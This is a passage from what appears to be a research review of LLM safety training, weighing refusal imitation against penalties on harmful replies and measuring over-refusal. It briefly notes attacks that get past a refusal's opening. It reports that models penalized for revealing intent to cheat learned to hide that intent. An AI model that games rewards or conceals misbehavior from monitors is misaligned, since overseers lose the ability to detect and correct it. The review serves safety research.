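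Imitating refusals is also a strong alternative to training on negative signal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model gave safe replies to about 95% of toxic prompts after fine-tuning on data that was about 5% refusals. *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that harmful data may not be necessary. Its models, which handle images as well as text, became safer after training on 2,000 harmless medical questions whose answers had been replaced with refusals, mixed with 5,000 normal examples. A fall in harmful answers after training on harmful samples is therefore weak evidence that the model learned something specific from them, because it may just be refusing more often.

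This is why safety studies increasingly also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. For example, a question about how to kill a computer process is harmless, even though it contains a word that can signal danger. A false negative could contribute to over-refusal by penalizing a legitimate answer to that question, but training a model to imitate refusals can also cause over-refusal without any negative weight.

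One argument for adding a penalty is that refusal training may affect only the opening of a reply, so an attacker who gets the model past the opening can still obtain the harmful content. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) therefore combines refusal training with an NPO penalty on harmful replies. It samples these replies from a copy of the model fine-tuned to comply with dangerous requests. The original model may assign them very low probability, which is when squeezing is worst, but the refusal training at least raises the probability of an alternative.

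Harmful samples can also help protect a model during later fine-tuning by making harmful training data easier to detect. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (2026) locates harmful tokens in new training data by comparing two reference models, one of them fine-tuned on unsafe replies. The attack success rate was 14.3% when that model was fine-tuned on 2,500 unsafe samples, 15.1% with 500 and 19.8% with 250, so a few hundred samples provide most of the benefit. The result does not show whether safety learned through negative weights survives later fine-tuning better than safety learned through imitation.

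Penalizing a model for detected misbehavior may also teach it to hide the misbehavior instead of stopping. OpenAI researchers found this in 2025 when they penalized reasoning that revealed an intent to cheat.

### Comparisons that change more than the sign

To isolate the effect of a negative weight, researchers would need to train the same starting model twice with the same good examples and settings, giving harmful responses a weight of zero in one run and a negative weight in the other. They would then need to measure both harmful answers and over-refusal. Each of the experiments above also changes something else.

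Recent safety studies mostly test something other than the effect of negative signal. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains reasoning models with reinforcement learning and ablates parts of the reward. Removing the reward for safety reasoning made the model substantially less safe, but this changes which responses score well, not how training treats low-scoring ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compares two kinds of supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but the methods differ in both data and loss, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The human ratings that favored A-LoL over DPO on safety have the same problem.

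Two of Duan and colleagues' runs come closest to isolating the effect of negative signal. Both used the generated replies as good examples, and only the DPO run added the harmful ones. The DPO run scored lower on harmfulness (–2.97 versus –1.44) and higher on MMLU (38.6% versus 27.0%). The runs also used different losses, since DPO compares the model with a reference model and ordinary fine-tuning does not. Staying close to the reference model could explain the higher MMLU score, but it probably doesn't explain the lower harmfulness, because the reference model was more harmful. The contrast with harmful replies is the more likely cause. This is a single comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and it did not measure over-refusal.
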